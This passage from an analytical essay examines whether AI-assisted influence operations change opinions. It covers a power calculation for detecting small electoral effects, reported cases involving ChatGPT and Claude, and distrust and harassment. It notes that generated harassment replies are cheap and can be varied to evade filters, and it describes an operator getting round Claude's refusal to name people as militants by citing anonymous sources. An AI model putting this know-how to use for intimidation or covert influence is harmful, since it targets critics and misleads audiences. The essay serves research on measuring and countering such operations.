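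The same operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian. These are useful to compare with the articles because much of the subject matter was the same and only the route differed. The articles reached Category Four and the comments Category Two, but any difference in visible engagement was much less clear. The comments drew few likes, views or replies, and Johnson reports that the articles often drew few comments or reactions too.

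The articles probably did reach more people, since many readers of a news site never react to anything. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. That figure is a poor guide to how many people read a single article, because Facebook shows a post to only some of a page's followers and most of those scroll past. An operator could still put the figure next to the headline in a report to the client.

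### DiResta's assessment

DiResta, who studies online manipulation, gave her own assessment in Lawfare three days before OpenAI published these cases. She accepts what the volume and quality views claim about production but leaves open the effect on public opinion. Her title separates production, persuasion and power, which correspond closely to output, changed opinion and political consequence.

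Her caution still applies after the October cases. They add evidence that operations using AI can get into real outlets, and one of them reached a politician, but OpenAI did not measure whether they changed anyone's opinion. OpenAI was similarly careful about the Chinese campaigns it exposed in June. It called the one against American data centres significant because it showed what the operators were testing, not because it seemed to have shifted opinion.

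The lack of evidence does not rule out effects that surveys cannot detect, and some researchers think these effects matter most. An operation might change the result of a very close vote, or do harm without persuading anyone.

### Small effects and close contests

About 78,000 votes in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin decided the 2016 American presidential election. If about 39,000 voters there, roughly one in 350, had switched sides in the right proportions across the three states, the other candidate would have won.

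No survey of 1,500 people could find an effect that small. A simple comparison between 750 exposed and 750 unexposed people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in voting only if it is about seven percentage points. Eady and colleagues had a more precise design because they followed the same people over time, but not nearly precise enough to close that gap. To detect a difference of 0.3 points when opinion is evenly divided, a simple comparison would need about

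7.84 × (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 0.003² ≈ 436,000 people in each group.

The Internet Research Agency could therefore have changed the result without the effect showing up in any survey, but so could a rainstorm in Detroit or a badly chosen advertisement. In a contest that close, almost anything could have been decisive, so the argument gives little reason to single out the Russian campaign without evidence that its effect was as large as those of other possible causes.

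A decisive effect is less likely because exposure was concentrated among a small share of people. Suppose the voters in those states had resembled Eady's sample, and the campaign had changed the votes of one in ten people in the most exposed 1%. It would have switched 0.1% of votes, about a third of what was needed. Even that estimate is high, because exposure was heaviest among strong Republicans, most of whom already intended to vote for the candidate the campaign favoured. The agency could also have discouraged people from voting, but a supporter who stays home changes the margin half as much as one who switches.

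To tip a close contest, cheap text would have to reach undecided people who live in the right place. An operation that places articles in a local newspaper might do this better than one that adds posts to an existing network. The port campaign from the earlier example would have an easier task still if the treaty went to a parliamentary vote, because it would need to worry a few dozen legislators instead of tens of thousands of voters.

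Some operations aim at audiences that small. The operator whom Anthropic tied to officials of the United Arab Emirates had Claude write testimony for two people to deliver at the United Nations Human Rights Council. Neither speech mentioned the Emirates. The operator also had Claude compile personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists. Anthropic describes the testimony as delivered in its summary of trends, but writes in its account of the case that it could not confirm that the testimony or the files reached their intended audiences. Views and likes would not show whether an operation like this worked, because one delegate who took the speech for an independent witness's account would matter more than a million impressions on X.

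### Distrust and harassment

An operation can do harm even if nobody believes its posts. People who learn that fake accounts are common may start to doubt real ones, and a government can then dismiss genuine critics as foreign bots. Eady and colleagues suggest that the long argument over Russian interference in the 2016 election may have damaged Americans' trust in elections, even though the Russian tweets themselves had no detectable effect on attitudes or votes.

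The campaign against data centres shows how this could happen. Nimmo described it to CyberScoop as a foreign operation joining an existing, genuine debate, and OpenAI did not claim that foreign propaganda was driving Americans' objections. But a resident who complains about a new data centre can now expect somebody to ask whether they are a real person. OpenAI had evidence about the accounts, but it also had an interest in the subject because it wants more data centres. Publishing such a case may warn people about fake accounts and also make them suspicious of their neighbours, and the case's Breakout rating measures neither effect.

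Cheap text could increase distrust because fluent writing would no longer be a sign that a person wrote it. This would happen even if state operations published no more than they do now, because scammers, advertisers and ordinary users have the same tools. It would be hard to tell how much of the distrust came from state-contracted posts, and the operators' own counts would not help. A contractor whose client wanted to spread distrust could also claim success either way, since people would either believe the posts and be deceived or reject them and become more suspicious.

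Harassment is easier to attribute because it has a particular target. The state-directed Chinese "cyber special operations" that OpenAI described aimed to silence and intimidate critics. Such an effort may need to reach only one person. A dissident who receives 1,000 abusive replies may stop posting without believing any of them, and a bystander who sees the replies may keep quiet too.

The volume view is strongest here. Writing 1,000 replies by hand would cost about $440 at the average price Musser estimated for posts. Generating 1,000 replies of 40 tokens each with a small model costs about two cents at late-2026 prices. The operator still needs accounts, and the target can block them or limit who may reply, but no reply has to attract followers or stay up for long. A model can also word each reply differently and mention details of the target's life, so that filters miss the replies and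 they feel more personal.

In the state-directed operation in the Central African Republic, the operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. In that country, one article could do more damage than a year of unread comments if a police commander believed it.

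Researchers could study such effects by asking targets whether they had stopped writing, moved house or lost work, and by comparing their activity before and after an attack. This would be easier than detecting a 0.3-point change in an election, because the targets are few and investigators often know their names. It would also measure an outcome that clients who order intimidation want, which a count of posts or views does not.
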